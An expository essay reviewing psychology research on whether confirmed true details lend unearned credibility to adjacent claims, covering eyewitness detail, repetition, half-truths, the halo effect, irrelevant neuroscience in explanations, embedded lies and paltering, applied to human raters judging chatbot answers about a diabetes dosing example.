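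Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) deliberately reversed the effect of adding a photo. They showed people predictions such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Rose in three months" with a photo of the first item, a photo of the second item or no photo. Photos of the first item made people more likely to accept the prediction, and photos of the second made them less likely. That fits the fluency explanation if a photo of the second item draws attention away from the sentence's subject. By the same reasoning, details could make an answer less convincing if they make it harder to follow. A paragraph packed with figures isn't easy to read, and the theory doesn't imply that an exact number must make a claim feel truer.

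Speed probably also matters. King-Nyberg found some evidence that photos influence quick judgments more than slow ones, and a rater with 15 minutes has far longer than three seconds. But the effect seems to last. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), people judged trivia claims with and without photos, then judged the same claims two days later without photos. The claims first shown with photos kept nearly the same advantage. Some participants may have remembered their first answers, which would preserve the advantage without any lasting feeling of truth.

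There is little evidence that concrete wording, as distinct from added detail, makes a claim more believable. A 2010 study with 46 participants found that people were more inclined to believe that a poet "wrote" a play than that the play "is by" the poet, with an effect of 0.48 on a measure similar to d. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the study in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* with about five times as many people, once in classrooms and once online. The effects were 0.08 and 0.11, and neither was clearly different from zero. But both versions of each sentence contained the same facts, so these results are little help in judging the effect of adding more facts to an answer.

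### Trivial details in testimony

Deciding between two witnesses who contradict each other is closer to a rater's task than judging a line of trivia is. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988), participants read about a civil case in which a car had hit a pedestrian and the two sides gave conflicting accounts. The relative amount of detail on each side influenced whom they believed and how they divided the blame. Other participants read about a robbery and murder, and the amount of detail in the prosecution witness's testimony influenced their judgments of guilt.

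Bell and Loftus followed this with two experiments in 1989, which Bell describes in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* In the second, students read a summary of a criminal trial in which the prosecution's eyewitness said the defendant was the culprit and the defence's eyewitness said he was not. In one version, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items", and in the other, "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". The prosecution witness mentioned only a few store items in both versions. In some summaries, she was also asked what the items were and said she couldn't remember.

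When the prosecution witness admitted this, 47% of the students who read the vague defence testimony voted guilty, compared with 6% of those who read about the Milk Duds. Two brand names that had nothing to do with who committed the crime apparently lowered the conviction rate by 41 percentage points. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the details had no significant effect on judgments of guilt.

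That condition makes processing fluency an unlikely explanation, because Milk Duds are equally easy to picture whether or not the other witness has forgotten them. The students seem to have inferred how reliable the witnesses were by comparing their memories, rather than relying on a feeling of truth. They thought the defence witness had a better memory for the culprit's face when she gave the brand names, and some participants in the 1988 experiments also cited better memory as a reason for their judgments.

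It may also be a bad inference, because the brand names should count in a witness's favour only if people who remember what someone dropped are also better at remembering his face. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified the culprit correctly were less accurate about peripheral details. If that holds generally, jurors should trust a witness's identification slightly less when the witness remembers the snacks correctly, even if someone has confirmed those details, which nobody had in the experiment.

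But in four studies, Bell and Jones (1994) found no statistically significant effect of minor details on how honest people seemed. This doesn't contradict the result about memory. Recalling a brand of sweets may suggest that a witness was paying attention, but a liar could invent one, so the detail is weak evidence of honesty. These four null results don't prove that details have no effect on perceived honesty. Still, together with the null result when the prosecution witness went unquestioned, they make it hard to treat the 41-point difference as typical. That difference came from a case in which one witness visibly failed to remember what the other remembered.

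Raters sometimes face a similar contrast when one answer cites a trial in 3,867 people and the other says only that "a large study" found a benefit. If raters reason as the mock jurors did, they will take the exact number as a sign that the first answer's writer knows the subject better. They may then trust that answer's recommendation more, even if the writer is a chatbot that copied the number.

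### What looking a claim up could add

Checking a claim also repeats it, so the patient count becomes more familiar to a rater who confirms it. Remembering the number while she switches pages could add to that familiarity. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2011) found that retrieving information from memory made it seem truer, more than seeing it repeated twice did and about as much as seeing it repeated four times. None of these experiments involved looking anything up, so the connection to checking is an inference.

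This does no harm for the patient count, which is correct and which the rater now has good reason to believe. But each time she returns to the answer for the next claim, she may also reread the advice to raise the dose. After five searches, she may have read that advice six times without checking it. If repetition affects the advice as it affects trivia statements, the advice will feel truer each time even though she has no new evidence for it, and she will score the answer when that feeling is strongest. Whether believing one claim makes people believe the claims around it is a separate question.

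An experiment that compared searchers only with people who read the answer once couldn't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of confirmation. It would also need a group that rereads the whole answer as often as the searchers do. If the rereaders believed the recommendation as strongly as the searchers did, and more strongly than people who read it once, repetition would be enough to explain the rise in belief. If the searchers believed it more than the rereaders did, confirmation must have increased their belief.

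Raters have some protection, because their job is to look for errors. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz, 2020) reports three experiments on the warnings about false statements that researchers often give participants. The effect of repetition on perceived truth was more than twice as large without a warning, and the difference persisted three to six days later. Many published experiments include such warnings, so they probably underestimate the effect on someone reading casually. A rater who starts an answer expecting mistakes is more like the participants who were warned. But those warnings came before the first reading, so the result doesn't show that becoming suspicious halfway through an answer helps.

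Phrasing claims as questions also seems to weaken the effect of repetition on belief. Mattavelli and colleagues showed some people statements, such as that the world's largest lithium deposits are in Bolivia, and showed others the same content as questions. In their first experiment, with 100 people, repetition had a large effect on belief for statements (d = 0.87) and a small, non-significant one for questions (d = 0.24). In a second experiment, with 325 people, the effect for questions was greatly reduced but still present, even when the questions appeared only at the first reading.

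Raters who look up a claim treat it as a question, which may partly protect them from the familiarity that checking creates. But this protection would apply to the wrong claims. In the diabetes example, the rater questions the five correct facts but not the bad recommendation.

Trying to be accurate may not make up for that. Mattavelli and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Brashier and colleagues asked participants to act as fact-checkers while reading false statements. The instruction eliminated the repetition effect when participants already knew enough to recognise the falsehood. When they didn't, the effect was about as large as for people not given the instruction. A diabetes specialist fact-checking the answer could recognise the recommendation as wrong on first reading, while a rater without medical training, trying just as hard, might find it more plausible each time she reread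 it.

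## Does a true claim lend belief to a doubtful one beside it?

Repetition and photographs can make a single claim feel truer, but spillover occurs only when belief in one claim changes belief in another. Psychologists have tested for this by putting a true statement next to a false one, or a scientific fact next to a poor explanation. Participants didn't look anything up, and most of the experiments simply presented the details. In one experiment, the experimenters vouched for the details. In another, participants could probably recognise the true statements from general knowledge, which is as close as this research comes to testing details that participants have confirmed themselves.

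### Half-truths

Barchetti, Neybert and colleagues (2022), in *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, wrote mock social media posts that joined two statements with the word "therefore". To find statements that readers would recognise as true or false, they first had 383 undergraduates rate 61 candidates. In one post, the true premise that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses led to the false conclusion that sustainability means choosing the environment over people. The paired statements had no real logical connection, and each served as the premise in some posts and the conclusion in others.

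In the first experiment, 287 people rated how truthful and honest a post was on a seven-point scale. They then saw it again with added red text meant to expose its flaw, answered some questions about themselves, and rated the original post a second time. The averages were:

| Premise | Conclusion | First rating | Rating after the red text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| True | False | 5.0 | 4.6 |
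| False | True | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| False | False | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Posts that opened with a true statement scored about a point higher, while the truth of the conclusion made no significant difference. The middle two rows contain the same statements in opposite orders, yet their first ratings differ by 0.9 points.

This looks like spillover, but it may not be. Let $p$ be 1 if the premise is true and 0 if it is false, and let $c$ be the same for the conclusion. Then

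$$\text{rating}\approx 4.0+1.1p+0.2c$$

gives every first rating to within 0.1. Readers who believed a false conclusion more after a true premise would produce this pattern. So would readers whose opinion of the conclusion never moved, but who marked the post mainly on its first half. There is some sense in marking it that way, since an argument from a false premise has already failed. Barchetti and colleagues asked only about the whole post, so their data can't separate the two possibilities. They also had no posts with a single statement, which leaves it unclear whether true premises raised the ratings or false ones lowered them.

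The distinction matters less for someone who scores whole answers, because her score will be wrong either way. If she weighs the premises five times as heavily as the conclusion, a bad conclusion will barely lower the score of an answer whose premises are right.

In the second experiment, 425 people read statements about genetically modified crops. Barchetti and colleagues also measured how profound each person found impressive-sounding nonsense such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". On the first rating, only the people least impressed by such nonsense showed the effect. They gave 3.3 and 3.1 to posts with a true premise, and 2.2 and 2.4 to posts with a false one. The people most impressed by the nonsense gave 3.9 to posts in which both statements were true and 3.7 to posts in which both were false.

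Surprisingly, the more discerning readers were the ones who showed the bias. A true opening can't make a post more believable unless the reader notices that it is true, and the less discerning readers apparently didn't. A rater who has just looked up the premise knows it is true, so she may be more like the discerning readers.

The subgroup result is shaky, though. The published table gives group sizes that add up to 287, the total for the first experiment, so it isn't clear how many people each average is based on. No independent team seems to have repeated either experiment. Barchetti and colleagues think a true opening makes the author seem credible and puts readers in an accepting frame of mind, but they didn't test that explanation.

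### Belief in what a claim implies

Asking directly about the second claim avoids the main problem with the half-truth experiments. In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) did this with 24 pairs of statements about history. The first statement in each pair was a false premise. Some premises implied a second statement that was also false. For example, if the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, it must have taken place during both world wars. Other premises conflicted with a second statement that was true. If no US astronaut has died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, the space shuttle Columbia can't have disintegrated over Texas in 2003.

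Participants learned that some of what they would read was false, then read some of the premises mixed with other statements. After a distraction, they rated how true various statements were, including the second halves of the pairs, which they had not seen before. After reading a premise, people rated the statements it implied as truer and those it contradicted as less true.

The drop for contradicted statements is more informative, because processing fluency could explain why a statement on a familiar topic feels truer but has no obvious way to explain why one feels less true. Mikell and Powell also cite an earlier experiment by Unkelbach and Rom, in which people responded faster to contradictions of statements they had read than to new statements, yet believed the contradictions less. Participants seem to have partly believed the premises and reasoned from them, even though they knew some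 of the statements were false.

Reading a premise shifted belief in the related statement only slightly, by 0.17 in the first experiment, 0.38 in the second and 0.14 in the third on the scale of Mikell and Powell's statistical model. In the second experiment, reading a premise raised later belief in the premise itself by 0.52. The third experiment had the most participants (475 in the main analysis) and the strictest precautions, including a reminder with every judgment that the statements might be false. The 95% interval for its effect ran from 0.01 to 0.27, and a simpler analysis that sorted the answers into "true" and "false" gave an interval that included zero.

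The first experiment also allows a rough comparison between details that are merely present and details marked as true. Mikell and Powell told 100 of their 400 recruits, chosen at random, that all the opening statements were facts. In Mikell and Powell (2022), *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, an earlier report of the first two experiments, this group's shift in belief was 0.53, about three times the figure for people who knew that some statements were false. The size of the difference is uncertain because the intervals around the two figures overlap and the groups had different tasks while reading. The direction is expected, since people who accept a premise should also accept what follows from it.

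By the same logic, confirming a fact should raise belief in whatever the rater thinks follows from it. This is harmless when the conclusion does follow. In the diabetes answer, though, "tighter control cut complications in the trial" doesn't imply "this woman of 82 should take more glipizide". A rater who misses the gap may treat the advice as a consequence of the fact, as in the wartime Tour de France example. The rater could make this mistake just by believing the premises and misjudging the inference, without any view of the writer's reliability, feeling of familiarity, or general good impression.

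### The halo effect

Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), which draws partly on army officers' ratings of their subordinates. For one set of three raters, ratings of physique correlated with ratings of intelligence, leadership and character at an average of 0.31, 0.39 and 0.28 respectively, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Thorndike thought such figures were too high and too even to reflect the men's real qualities. He concluded that raters form a general impression of a person and let it influence their judgment of each trait.

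However, Thorndike had no independent measure of how closely the traits really went together. Perhaps fitter men did make better leaders. Psychologists have argued about this ever since, because a correlation between two ratings can come from the people rated as well as from the rater. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is There a General Factor in Ratings of Job Performance?*, tried to separate the two using 90 years of studies of job performance ratings. They estimated that halo inflated the correlations between a supervisor's ratings of different aspects of performance by 33%, and between a colleague's ratings by 63%. Inflation of 33% would make a true correlation of 0.6 look like 0.8. But with halo and other errors removed, a single general factor still accounted for 60% of the variation in performance, which means that workers who were good at one part of the job did tend to be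 good at the rest.

So if a rater gives accurate answers high marks for reasoning, the correlation alone can't show how much of it is halo.

An experiment can settle this by changing one quality and holding the others fixed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a videotaped interview with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one version and cold and distant in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the two tapes, but his face and accent were the same.

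Students who saw the cold version said, wrongly, that their dislike of the instructor had not affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent. They thought instead that their dislike of those features had made them like him less. Asking raters whether five correct facts influenced their opinion of the reasoning may therefore reveal very little.

Nisbett and Wilson's experiment tested only part of what a halo effect would require here. It showed that an overall impression altered judgments of particular features, such as an accent. When a rater checks only part of an answer, the confirmed facts would first have to improve her overall impression, which would then have to improve her opinion of the reasoning. Judging an accent is also largely a matter of taste, whereas reasoning can be plainly wrong. A rater who can see the fault may mark the reasoning down however much she likes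 the rest of the answer.

### Irrelevant science in bad explanations

The closest test of whether facts improve ratings of reasoning is *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation to rate from −3 to +3. Some explanations were good, while the bad ones only restated the finding. Half of each kind also contained neuroscience that had no bearing on the logic.

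One of the findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, which is called the "curse of knowledge." The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know than when judging what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. The irrelevant addition was that brain scans link the curse to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. Even if that is correct, it doesn't make the bad explanation any less circular.

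Among 81 people with no training in neuroscience, adding an irrelevant sentence or phrase about neuroscience raised the average rating of bad, circular explanations from −0.73 to 0.16. The average rating of good explanations hardly changed, going from 0.86 to 0.90. The addition closed more than half of the gap in ratings between bad and good explanations. Twenty-two students taking a class in cognitive neuroscience also rated bad explanations higher when they contained neuroscience. Forty-eight experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when neuroscience was added.

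These experiments resemble the diabetes example more closely than the others do. A non-expert could look up the frontal lobe claim, and confirming it would not support the explanation. Participants also had the whole explanation in front of them. A reader who can follow the logic need not judge it by the writer's knowledge of the brain, but a reader who can't might reasonably take that knowledge as a good sign. That would explain why the experts were not misled. It would also mean that some of the novices made a sensible inference that failed because the experimenters had attached the same neuroscience to both good and bad explanations.

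Adding neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, and people may prefer longer explanations. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found in a study of 322 people that length and neuroscience each independently raised ratings. In a second study, 255 people chose between a good and a bad explanation side by side, much as raters choose between two AI answers. According to the summary in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, they usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

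Pictures of brains seem to add little to an explanation's appeal. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 385 students. Irrelevant neuroscience text raised the ratings of both good and circular explanations, and brain images had no further effect. In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Farah and Hook reviewed the evidence and likewise found little support for a special influence of brain images. These findings suggest that the content of the added text matters here. They don't contradict the effect of photographs on trivia claims, since judging an explanation is a different task.

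### Does this happen outside neuroscience?

People may like neuroscience in particular, or they may like any detail that refers to a more basic level of science. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested the second idea in six fields in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. They added irrelevant chemistry to explanations in biology, irrelevant physics to explanations in chemistry, and so on. Experts confirmed that the additions explained nothing, and no two versions of an explanation differed in length by more than four words.

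One item concerned male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females but also do so when only other males are nearby. The good explanation was that the males are territorial and bob their heads as a threat. The bad one was that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. Some participants also read that aggressive behaviour goes with high testosterone, which is true but doesn't improve the bad explanation.

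Across all six fields, explanations with irrelevant detail averaged 1.26 on the same scale from −3 to +3, and those without it averaged 1.04. Good and bad explanations differed far more, averaging 1.76 and 0.53. Among the 147 online workers, the detail raised ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but ratings of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. Among the 112 undergraduates, there was no clear sign that bad explanations gained more than good ones. Weisberg says in Penn Almanac's *People prefer reductive explanations* that people can tell good explanations from bad, and that within that "you get a bump" from the added detail.

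The evidence is weaker for each field on its own. The increase in ratings was statistically significant only when neuroscience was added to psychology. In physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience it was marginal, and in social science the added psychology lowered ratings. So it isn't very surprising that Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to reproduce the general effect in three preregistered online experiments, which used materials and procedures similar or identical to the original ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker than people had thought and may be changing over time.

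The effect of neuroscience itself has held up better. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people, which found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople's ratings. In Väth and colleagues' own preregistered online study of 430 people at six levels of expertise, irrelevant neuroscience also raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise grew. Unlike in the 2008 experiments, it didn't help bad explanations significantly more than good ones.

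Väth and colleagues also report a classroom exercise with a different result. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. The good version scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The bad version scored −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. Adding neuroscience apparently lowered these students' ratings of the good explanation and had little effect on their ratings of the bad one. But the exercise used a single item, and in the online study ratings varied about as much between items as between good and bad explanations. A result from one well-chosen example, such as an answer about diabetes, might not hold for another.

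The online study also shows how hard it is to tell good explanations from bad ones. Good explanations averaged 0.89, while the bad ones, which were circular and explained nothing, averaged 0.20. Even some people with years of experience in neuroscience or related fields gave the bad ones two or three points. If raters can barely tell the two apart in explanations only a few sentences long, even a small increase in ratings from irrelevant facts could change which answer they prefer.

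It is less clear which facts would produce this effect. A patient count isn't a detail from a more basic science, and none of these studies tested dates, sample sizes or quotations. The claim about how glipizide acts on the pancreas is a closer match because it describes how the drug works at the level of an organ. It may make the advice to take more seem better explained, although it is a reason for caution.

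### When the reader finds an error

If true claims can raise belief in the claims around them, false ones may lower it. In the worked example with careful and careless sources, one wrong fact should lower trust in the reasoning by more than three right ones raise it. An old legal maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), goes further. Its usual modern form lets jurors disregard all of a witness's testimony if the witness deliberately lied about something important. But most errors in an answer are mistakes, not lies.

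In the first half-truth experiment, a false premise lowered the average rating by 1.2 points compared with a post in which both statements were true, while a false conclusion lowered it by 0.3. These ratings are of the whole post, so they don't measure how much a false premise reduced belief in a true conclusion.

Participants in that experiment rated the post again after reading red text that pointed out what was wrong with it. When both statements were true, the flaw was that the conclusion didn't follow from the premise, much as in the diabetes answer. Ratings for those posts fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and ratings for the other three kinds fell by 0.4 points each. Posts with a true premise still rated above the midpoint of the scale after readers had seen the flaw. No group rated the post twice without reading the red text, so some of the drop may have come from the repeat rating alone.

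In the second experiment, a true premise seems to have partly shielded posts from criticism. Among the people most impressed by profound-sounding nonsense, the red text lowered the scores of posts with a false premise by 1.0 and 1.3 points, but those of posts with a true premise by only 0.3 and 0.5. Half-truths with a true premise and a false conclusion did not fall significantly among either the most or the least impressed. But in the middle group, their scores fell from 3.4 to 2.2, more than those of posts with a false premise and a true conclusion, which fell from 3.3 to 2.5. Given the doubt about the group sizes, these results do little more than justify running a better experiment.

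How sure a source sounds also matters. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, compared witnesses who made an error confidently with witnesses who made it while admitting doubt. The error damaged the confident witnesses' overall credibility more, and could even leave them seeming less credible than the doubtful ones. Participants learned of the errors from the case materials rather than by checking.

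This looks like an inference about the source and not just a bad impression spreading. When a witness is wrong about something she was sure of, it makes sense to doubt the other things she is sure of, because her confidence has proved a poor guide. The error reveals less about her reliability if she had said she was unsure. An exact figure stated without a hedge is like confident testimony, so a chatbot that gets one wrong might lose more trust than one that wrote "about 4,000 patients", though this extrapolates from courtroom scenarios.

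Lowering trust after an error can still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a second answer about the mother with diabetes recommends that she ask her doctor about reducing the glipizide, because her blood sugar has dropped too low twice, but wrongly dates the trial to 1996. A rater who looks up the date will find a mistake in the second answer and none in the first. That is a reason to trust the second writer a little less, but the date has almost no bearing on whether a frail woman of 82 should take a drug that has already made her fall. If the rater prefers the first answer because of the mistake, she will have chosen the more dangerous advice after an accurate check.

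## How do liars use true and checkable details?

In the experiments on half-truths and bad explanations, researchers chose which true statements to put next to the doubtful ones. Liars make that choice themselves, and may include a true detail because a listener could confirm it. Psychologists have studied how people make this choice, mostly by asking them to lie about how they spent part of a day. In nearly all of these experiments, nobody checked the details.

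### Lies inside true accounts

An embedded lie is a false statement inside an otherwise true account. *The Effect of Embedded Lies on the Verbal Quality of Statements* (Verigin, 2019) describes two kinds. In the first, an arsonist who needs an alibi for yesterday describes a real visit to the gym and lies only about when it happened. He can answer questions about the visit easily because almost all of his details come from memory. In the second, a burglar describes his real day and invents only the two hours in which he broke into a house, so the invented part is surrounded by true details.

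Liars seem to borrow from their own experience when they can. In *Exploring Liars' Strategies for Creating Deceptive Reports*, Leins, Fisher and Ross (2013) asked 35 people in one study and 22 in a second to describe a real event, then lie about it, and then explain how they had chosen what to say. When lying, 67% of participants in the first study and 86% in the second described a different event that had really happened to them. Most of the individual details were also real, and they tended to be recent and routine.

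These samples are small, but a collection of 2,088 statements shows a similar mixture. In *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis*, participants described an event from their own lives twice, once truthfully and once deceptively. About two thirds of a typical deceptive version was true.

People who consider themselves good liars say they use true details deliberately. Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 194 people online for *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* and asked them to rate their own skill at deceiving others. When shown a list of strategies, 65% of the self-described good liars chose embedding the lie in a true story, compared with 26% of the poor liars. The good liars were also more likely to say they gave details the other person couldn't check (52% against 24%). These percentages imply that at least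 11 of the 68 good liars chose both strategies. A liar can combine them by keeping the checkable details in the true parts of the story and using uncheckable ones for the lie.

Nobody tested whether the self-described good liars could fool anyone. They also differed less from the self-described poor liars when people described their strategies in their own words. In those answers, 28% of the good liars and 14% of the poor ones mentioned using true information, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

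### Does the truth around a lie improve it?

A lie might be more convincing if the liar can copy the style and detail of the true parts. Verigin and colleagues found some support for this in *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information*, in which 144 people each gave a statement about two tasks. Some told the truth about both, some lied about both, and others lied about only one. Lies told after a true account scored 30.1 for richness of detail, compared with 21.6 for lies told after another lie. Lies told before a true account scored 33.0, compared with 25.4 for lies told before another lie. But people who lied about only one task had just carried out the other, so they had fresh material to borrow, which people who lied about both may not have had.

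The difference disappeared in a more realistic experiment, *Embedding lies into truthful stories does not affect their quality*, which Verigin ran with Ewout Meijer and Aldert Vrij. They asked 111 people to imagine that the police suspected them of a burglary between 1pm and 3pm. A third of the participants described their day truthfully, a third lied only about those two hours, and a third invented the whole day. Accounts of the two hours scored 21.2 for richness of detail when they were true, 15.2 when they were lies embedded in a true day, and 14.2 when the whole day was invented, so telling the truth about the rest of the day hardly changed how detailed the lie was. *A comparable truth baseline improves truth/lie discrimination* likewise found no evidence that liars match the detail of their lies to that of their true statements. So if embedding helps liars, it is probably because listeners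 give them credit for the true parts.

### The verifiability approach

If liars worry about getting caught, they should avoid saying things that an investigator could check. But they also know that a vague story sounds suspicious. They can solve both problems by adding vivid details that nobody could confirm, such as a rabbit that startled them while they were alone in a park. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, turned this idea into a way of detecting lies, called the verifiability approach. Trained coders apply it to a statement in three steps:

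1. They mark every detail about what the person saw, heard, felt or did, and about where and when it happened.
2. They label a detail verifiable if someone identifiable took part or was watching, or if a bank card, phone or camera could have recorded it.
3. They count the verifiable details, or work out what share of all the details they make up.

Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, illustrate how details are coded with a student's account of buying a sandwich. What the person at the counter said counts as a verifiable detail, because an investigator could use the place and time to find that person. The student's feeling of being overwhelmed by the choice doesn't count as a detail at all. "Verifiable" therefore covers more than the checkable claims in a chatbot's answer. It also means only that a detail could be checked, since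 the coders never question the person at the counter.

In the first test, 38 people wrote about what they had done in a recent half-hour. The liars gave fewer verifiable details than the truth-tellers and about as many unverifiable ones. In a second experiment, Nahari and colleagues compared 44 people who had committed a mock crime with 43 who had not, and told half of them beforehand that someone would examine how checkable their statements were. Among those warned, truth-tellers averaged 17.9 verifiable details and liars 7.0, a very large difference (d = 1.14). The warning seems to work because honest people respond by naming witnesses and mentioning receipts, while liars have few to offer. Even so, more than half of the 44 mock criminals later said that over a fifth of their statement was true.

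Verschuere and colleagues repeated the version with the warning at a Dutch university. Of 72 participants, some stole an exam paper from a mailbox and the others went about their normal business on campus. Truth-tellers again gave more verifiable details, but the effect was less than half as large (d of about 0.5). Counting all the details, checkable or not, separated the two groups better (d = 0.80), as it had in the original experiment. Deciding which details are checkable may therefore add nothing to a simple count of all of them.

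Two meta-analyses found similar average effects. *The verifiability approach* (2021) combined 20 comparisons involving 1,532 people and found an effect of 0.42, on a measure close to d, for the number of verifiable details. The effect size depended on whether interviewees had received the warning. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 comparisons and found a d of 0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.74. If the counts follow a bell curve, a d of 0.49 means that a randomly chosen truth-teller gives more verifiable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

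That is a weak basis for judging any one person, and the method may do worse outside the laboratory. In the second meta-analysis, the effect was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi, which is encouraging for police work, but smaller when participants had an incentive to seem credible, as real suspects do. Verschuere and colleagues also point out that all 13 published reports in an earlier review had at least one of the method's three inventors as a co-author. Tests by a method's inventors tend to show larger effects than independent tests.

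### Which part of the story the details concern

The verifiability approach treats checkable details as a sign of honesty, yet an embedded liar can supply plenty of them. This looks like a contradiction, but liars have reason to avoid checkable details only about the lie itself. They can safely offer them about everything else. Verigin's alibi experiment shows the difference, because the coding covered the two hours of the burglary separately as well as the whole day. The average numbers of verifiable details were:

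| Account | 1pm to 3pm | Rest of the day | Whole day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True throughout | 3.14 | 6.43 | 9.57 |
| False only from 1pm to 3pm | 2.14 | 6.00 | 8.14 |
| Invented throughout | 2.70 | 5.30 | 8.00 |

Embedded liars gave about a third fewer verifiable details than truth-tellers for the two hours that mattered, but only 15% fewer for the whole day, so someone who counts details across the whole statement will find it harder to notice what is missing. With 37 people in each group, even the two-hour difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Verigin also didn't warn participants that anyone would look for verifiable details, so the table illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about its size.

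Confirming details can mislead a judge more than counting them does. The embedded liars described their day mostly truthfully apart from the burglary, and about three quarters of their verifiable details concerned those other parts of the day. A detective who phones a friend the liar met for breakfast will probably hear that the breakfast took place. That call could expose someone who invented the whole day, but not someone who lied only about the burglary.

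Suppose a suspect is equally likely to be truthful, an embedded liar who lies only about 1pm to 3pm, or someone who invented everything, and that a call to check his account of the morning always exposes the last kind. Before the call, there is a one in three chance that his account of 1pm to 3pm is true. If the morning is confirmed, the chance rises to one in two, because only truth-tellers and embedded liars remain. This increase is justified spillover, but confirming dinner and the bus ride home as well would leave the chance at one in two, because both kinds of suspect would pass those checks.

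Even the first rise depends on liars not expecting the check. If suspects who would have invented the whole day know that detectives will phone the breakfast companion, they can describe the morning truthfully and lie only about the afternoon. Two thirds of suspects are then embedded liars. The companion always confirms the morning, but the chance that the account of the afternoon is true stays at one in three, so a detective who still treats the confirmed breakfast as evidence about the burglary trusts the account too much.

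One experiment comes close to testing whether people make this mistake. In *A within-statement baseline comparison for detecting lies*, Verigin, Meijer and Vrij gave 148 people one alibi each, either true throughout or containing an embedded lie, and asked whether the account of 1pm to 3pm was true. They told half of the readers that other evidence had confirmed everything before 1pm and after 3pm, though the readers hadn't confirmed it themselves. Those readers were right 55% of the time and the others 51%, which isn't a reliable difference.

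The results showed no significant sign that the confirmation made readers more trusting (p = 0.24). More trusting readers would have recognised more of the true accounts and missed more of the lies. In a related experiment, reported in *Detecting deception using comparable truth baselines* (2023), observers who first encountered a true statement from a person became worse at recognising that person's other true statements, and no better or worse at recognising lies. If anything, they seem to have become more suspicious.

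Both results count against the idea that confirmed details automatically make the rest of a statement more believable. But Verigin and colleagues told readers to compare the confirmed parts with the two hours in question and look for changes. That instruction encourages suspicion, which could have cancelled out any extra trust. Readers were suspicious anyway, and the two groups together called 59% of the true accounts and 66% of the false ones lies. A rater who looks up facts to decide whether an answer is good enough has a different task, and may take the confirmed facts as a reason to stop looking.

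### Misleading people without a false statement

A thorough checker could still catch a lie embedded among true details, because the story contains a false statement. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, leaves no false statement to find. For example, a buyer might ask whether a car has any problems, and the seller, who knows the gearbox is failing, might reply that the car passed its inspection last month and has new tyres. The buyer can confirm both facts and still wrongly believe that the car has no serious problems.

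Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues distinguish paltering from lying by omission in *Artful Paltering* (2017). Someone who lies by omission passively leaves out relevant information. The seller leaves out the gearbox, but also actively offers other facts to create a false impression. The paper reports two pilot studies and six experiments, and describes paltering as common in negotiations. According to Time, the research involved more than 1,750 participants, and in one study more than half of the business executives admitted to paltering. In a 2014 version of the paper, Rogers and colleagues wrote that paltering can help negotiators get a better deal but also carries risks.

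In Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers says some studies suggest that people who palter, or mislead with true statements, feel less deceptive than liars do, although the effect on the listener is the same. If so, someone who would never invent a trial result might still cite a real one that doesn't apply.

One reason for caution about the experimental results is that other researchers have accused one of the paper's co-authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a page where the paper's authors can explain where the data for each study came from. Its existence isn't evidence that anything is wrong with these studies, and the distinction between paltering and lying doesn't depend on their results.

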